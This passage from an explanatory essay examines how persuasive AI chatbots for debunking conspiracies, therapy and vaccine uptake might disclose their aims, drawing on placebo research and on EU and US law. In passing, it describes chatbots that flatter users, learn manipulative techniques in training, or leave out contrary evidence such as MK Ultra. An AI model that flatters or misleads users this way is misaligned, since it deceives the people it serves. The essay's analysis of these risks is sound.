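Researchers could test whether disclosure improves people's judgment or just makes them more suspicious. They could give some people sound arguments and others weak ones, and disclose the aim to half of each group. Disclosure would be improving judgment if it mainly made the weak arguments less persuasive, and just raising suspicion if it reduced the effect of both equally. Researchers could also let everyone hear a good case for the other side afterwards. If people who hadn't known the aim were then no more persuaded than those who had, their extra persuasion would have come from hearing only one side.

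### Can therapy work if the user knows how it works?

Disclosure seems riskier for a therapeutic chatbot, because much of its benefit may come from warmth and the user's expectation of getting better. Doctors have long had a similar worry about placebos, treatments with no active ingredient. Many assumed a placebo could help only if the patient believed it was a real drug.

Research on open-label placebos, which patients know to be placebos, has challenged the assumption that placebos work only when patients are deceived. In 2010, the Harvard researcher Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues published a three-week trial with 80 people who had irritable bowel syndrome. They gave one group pills and told them that the pills were inert, like sugar pills, and that placebos can have powerful effects. In this group, 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of people who got no pills but had similar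 contact with staff. In a larger trial that Anthony Lembo and colleagues published in 2021, open-label placebos relieved symptoms about as well as placebos that patients thought might be a real drug.

The benefits of open-label placebos show up mostly in what patients report, and much less in objective measurements. As in the waitlist trials of chatbots, patients' hopes may have influenced how they rated their symptoms. The patients had also volunteered for the trials and heard an encouraging explanation, which may have been part of the treatment.

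Still, the research suggests that a therapeutic chatbot could explain how it may help without becoming less effective. It might tell a user that many people feel better after writing down a harsh thought and examining it, and that some of the benefit may come from just having somewhere to talk. This is consistent with the Swedish trial of therapy feedback, in which what people were told about who wrote the feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms.

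The placebo comparison fits warmth and encouragement better than it fits changes of belief. A patient can swallow a pill knowing that it is sugar, but a woman who thinks she always fails people can't believe that others usually rely on her just because it would cheer her up. She has to think it is true. If the chatbot disclosed that it suggests this to everyone, whatever they have done, the suggestion would stop working, and it should. An honest explanation can preserve the exercise's benefit only if the program actually helps her look at the evidence.

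The results on flattery are a reason for caution. If warmth still comforts people who know it comes from software, praise may still mislead them too. Telling users that a chatbot is software can't make up for the chatbot telling every one of them they were right.

### Three sample disclosures

The researchers behind the conspiracy experiments have a public version of their chatbot called DebunkBot. According to *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), its landing page invites visitors to "Test your beliefs against an AI" and asks, "Will you change your mind?" These lines make the aim fairly obvious. The analysis objects that the name implies that the visitor's belief is bunk, and that the invitation sounds like a contest the visitor wins by refusing to budge. A plainer notice might read:

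> This is an AI chatbot run by Northfield University. It will use evidence to argue against the conspiracy theory you describe, and it will choose its arguments based on what you write. It sometimes gets facts wrong. You can read its instructions here, and you can end the conversation at any time.

This notice leaves out who funds the project and how often the chatbot makes mistakes. It also doesn't warn people that their belief in other theories may weaken, or that changing their minds could cause trouble with their friends. The notice commits the chatbot to arguing against even a real conspiracy such as MK Ultra. The university could fix this by instructing the chatbot to follow the evidence and changing the notice to match.

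For the therapeutic chatbot, the notice should also make clear that users can choose a different kind of help:

> This is a self-help program, not a person or a therapist. It will help you question harsh thoughts about yourself and look for fairer ones. Its only information about you is what you type, so its encouragement isn't a judgment of your character. If you'd rather talk without having your thoughts challenged, you can choose "Just listen." Staff may read messages that suggest you are in danger.

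The notice doesn't mention that the average benefit is small and uncertain, or that some people grow attached to chatbots. The deployer could explain both on a linked page. The chatbot still has to ask before it questions a religious duty or a complaint about a partner, because no notice can list every belief the chatbot might challenge.

A health service could tell a hesitant parent:

> This is an AI chatbot from your regional health service. We recommend the HPV vaccine, and the chatbot will try to answer your doubts about it. It will also tell you about side effects, including rare ones. It doesn't use your medical records. You can read our leaflet or speak to a nurse instead.

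"We recommend" shows which way the chatbot will try to persuade parents and sounds less threatening than "instructed to change your opinion." Parents already expect a health service to have a view on vaccines. The notice leaves out how likely each side effect is, which the chatbot can explain when a parent asks. It also leaves out whether the service has vaccination targets and how long it keeps the conversation. Those details belong on a linked page, but if staff earn bonuses for meeting the targets, the parent should know that before the conversation starts.

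## What does the law require?

Chatbots in the European Union (EU) have to identify themselves as AI, but they generally don't have to reveal that they are meant to change people's minds. The EU bans manipulative AI only when significant harm is likely, so most persuasion for good ends is legal there. The United States has no equivalent national law. Some states regulate AI therapy and companion chatbots, mainly to keep software from replacing licensed therapists and to protect users who may be suicidal.

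### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. The first ban, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains that this ban applies only if several conditions are all met. Someone must have marketed or used the system, and the other conditions concern its technique, the affected person's decision, and the harm.

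A subliminal technique, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to see, works without people consciously noticing it. A manipulative technique aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting a bias or a weakness. A technique can be manipulative even if people notice it, as long as they can't resist it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. The deployer doesn't have to intend the manipulation or deception, because a chatbot can learn to manipulate people during training.

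The Commission doesn't normally treat a chatbot's accidental falsehood as a deceptive technique if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards. It is less lenient in sensitive contexts such as health, education and elections, where errors can do serious damage. A vaccine chatbot that gets a side effect wrong therefore has less protection than a debunking chatbot that gets a date wrong.

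The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI might affect their behavior. The Commission thinks interfering with how people form beliefs can count too. But Article 5 itself refers to decisions, and someone who stops believing NASA faked the moon landing may not have decided to do anything.

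The Commission points to consumer cases in which the EU's Court of Justice found that accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. A chatbot that leaves out MK Ultra to make its case look stronger could mislead people in this way, even if every claim it makes is correct.

Finally, the distorted behavior must cause significant harm to the person or somebody else, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. The ban could apply even if the developer did not intend the harm.

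### Why truthful debunking is usually legal

The ban would not normally cover a debunking chatbot that argues truthfully. Its evidence helps people make informed decisions, and correcting a false belief about the moon landing, for example, is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm.

The ban also doesn't cover what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. A lawful persuader gives people relevant and accurate information, leaves them free to judge it, and may appeal to their emotions. The Commission also expects the persuader to explain the AI's objectives, and says that people in persuasive interactions know about the attempt to influence them. The standard conspiracy chatbot doesn't fit this description, because participants had read that it was neutral.

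Hiding the aim probably wouldn't make the chatbot illegal under Article 5, since significant harm would still be unlikely. The harm condition can even exempt methods that bypass people's awareness. The European Commission gives the example, without mentioning consent, of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. This use falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

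The ban in Article 5 applies only where there is both what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, which comes from the manipulation itself, and outcome harm, which comes from its results. A chatbot that lied to a parent about side effects could therefore fall outside the ban if the child was vaccinated safely. EU consumer law may fill part of this gap because it prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm, but it may not cover a public health service that isn't selling anything.

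Article 5 has a second ban that protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the AI impaired an informed decision. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, quotes the Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Long-term depression might count as a disability. Loneliness isn't a vulnerability this ban covers, although the first ban could cover a chatbot that exploits it.

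These examples show how the Commission reads the Act, but the guidelines are non-binding and the Court of Justice makes the final interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Court may have had little chance to rule on the bans. About a year after they took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

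### Does medical treatment get an exception?

Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret an EU law. *Recital 29*, as published by the European Commission, leaves room for medical practices, including "psychological treatment of a mental disease." Practitioners must follow the applicable law and medical standards, such as by obtaining explicit consent from patients or their legal representatives.

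The Commission accepts that AI could use subliminal techniques in psychological treatment, but only with explicit consent. A clinic might use this exception to treat a phobia with images shown too briefly for the patient to notice. Ordinary cognitive restructuring shouldn't need the exception, because users examine their thoughts openly.

Under the exception, some treatments require consent, but consent alone is never enough. A company can't avoid medical standards by getting users to click "I agree." It would also have trouble relying on the exception if it told users that its app was for self-help, not medical treatment.

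An earlier draft of the law was more explicit about the role of consent. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion* quotes a clause that exempted AI for "approved therapeutic purposes on the basis of specific informed consent." The final Article 5 doesn't contain that clause.

Outside medicine, the Commission treats consent as one way to show that a technique isn't manipulative. A language-learning program could use subliminal techniques if users were told about them and freely agreed. But the stop-smoking example suggests a deployer may not need consent if its method is unlikely to do serious harm. Article 5 therefore protects people from dangerous persuasion without giving them a general right to decide whether an AI may try to change their minds.

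### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. People must receive this information by the start of their first interaction. The rule exempts some law enforcement systems and cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as telling people that they are interacting with AI. A banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" can be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant." The exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious is narrow, and a company can't rely on it merely because most people have heard of chatbots.

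One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings. These include health advice, long conversations with distressed users, and companion chatbots that people may become attached to. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems unsure. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

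All of this concerns identity disclosure. The Commission requires the notice to say that the chatbot is artificial and not human, but not what it aims to do or which position it argues for. The Commission's guidance on wording may be broader. A notice that mentions only the technology, such as "this system uses LLMs," is inadequate partly because it doesn't explain the system's function or what it means for the user. A regulator could argue that a persuasive chatbot's function is to persuade, so the notice must say so, but that would stretch the guidance.

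The European Commission says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, must also disclose the person they act for. A vaccine chatbot that books appointments might therefore have to name the health service, while one that only answers questions might not.

The notice requirement also falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the chatbot or puts their name on it. Suppose a health service buys a general chatbot and instructs it to encourage vaccination. The seller must ensure that the chatbot identifies itself as AI, but may know nothing about the health service's aim. A rule requiring disclosure of intent would need to apply to the deployer, here the health service, because it chose that aim.

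The AI Act doesn't cover systems developed and used only for scientific research, so a European team could repeat the conspiracy experiments without the notice. Research ethics and data protection rules would still apply, and the team would have to follow Article 50 if it later opened the same chatbot to the public.

Recent amendments haven't changed this. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the first substantive changes to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), they added two bans to Article 5 that apply from December 2. These cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the changes give older systems more time to meet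 a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but don't delay the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

### What political advertisers must disclose

The EU demands more openness from political advertisers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarize the rules in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Under Regulation 2024/900, a political advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor. An advertiser that uses personal data to target people must also explain its main targeting criteria and the reasoning behind them.

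Under the political advertising rules, a voter who sees an advertisement can learn that someone is trying to influence them, who is paying, and why they were chosen. Article 50 doesn't require any of this to be disclosed to a chatbot's user. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the political advertising rules don't cover chatbots, but suggest them as a model for new rules on AI persuasion. They also want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit, because a deployer could otherwise describe its aim misleadingly.

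### US rules on AI therapy and companions

Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. These professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself, or detect clients' emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

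The Illinois law also defines consent strictly. If a professional wants AI to help with a session that is recorded or transcribed, the client must agree specifically and in writing, and can withdraw that agreement later. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count. But a client's consent can't authorize a company to offer therapy from the AI itself, even if the client is an adult who fully understands the chatbot and wants to use it. In the EU, by contrast, explicit consent can help make an unusual treatment lawful.

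Self-help materials are exempt if they don't claim to offer therapy. A printed worksheet clearly qualifies. It isn't obvious whether a chatbot that disputes users' thoughts but calls itself a self-help program also qualifies, because responding to each answer is closer to what a therapist does.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable user might mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

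A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It doesn't mention other aims, so a bot that posed as a retired engineer to talk people out of a conspiracy theory would probably not break it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A chatbot sold as a treatment for major depression would usually need the FDA's authorization, while one sold for managing everyday stress might count as a low-risk wellness product. Two very similar chatbots could therefore fall under different rules because of what their makers claim about them. When an FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not yet authorized any, though it had authorized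 some apps that deliver therapy exercises without generative AI.

FDA review can show whether a treatment is safe and works for its stated purpose, but it isn't designed to decide whether a chatbot should question a user's religious guilt or anger at a partner.

### The three cases

The table assumes that each chatbot is available to the public and tells the truth.

| Rule | Conspiracy chatbot | Therapy chatbot | Vaccine chatbot |
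|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Normally outside | Normally outside; consent matters for unusual techniques | Normally outside |
| EU notice that it is an AI | Required | Required, probably with reminders | Required, probably with reminders |
| EU political advertising rules | Don't apply | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| Illinois therapy law | Doesn't apply | Forbids offering it as therapy; self-help is less clear | Doesn't apply |
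| California companion law | Probably doesn't apply | May apply if it sustains a relationship | Probably doesn't apply |
| FDA device rules | Don't apply | Apply if it claims to treat a disease | Probably don't apply |
| Specific duty to disclose its persuasive aim | None | None, apart from clinicians' own duties | None |

The last row shows the largest gap. Political advertisers in the EU must identify themselves, and EU consumer law requires businesses to make their commercial intent clear. But a university that wants to correct conspiracy theories, or a health service that wants more children vaccinated, is usually neither a political advertiser nor a seller. These disclosure rules therefore tend not to cover persuaders who have, or say they have, good ends.

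Data protection law comes closest to filling this gap. Organizations in the EU must tell people why they are processing their personal data. That data could include the reasons someone gives a chatbot for holding a belief. But a privacy notice might describe the purpose only as "providing this service."

A general duty to disclose persuasive aims would burden free speech, because it would require a warning on every article and leaflet meant to change minds. A narrower rule could cover only AI systems that deployers use to deliberately change people's beliefs. Regulators would still need to look beyond a chatbot's instructions, which don't always mention persuasion.

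None of these rules specifically requires a chatbot to stop arguing when a user has heard enough, or to mention strong evidence on the other side. Nor do they require a deployer to show that it has the standing to choose which beliefs to change. A deployer could display a clear AI notice, obey every rule in the table, and still spend months quietly trying to change users' minds about a subject they never raised.
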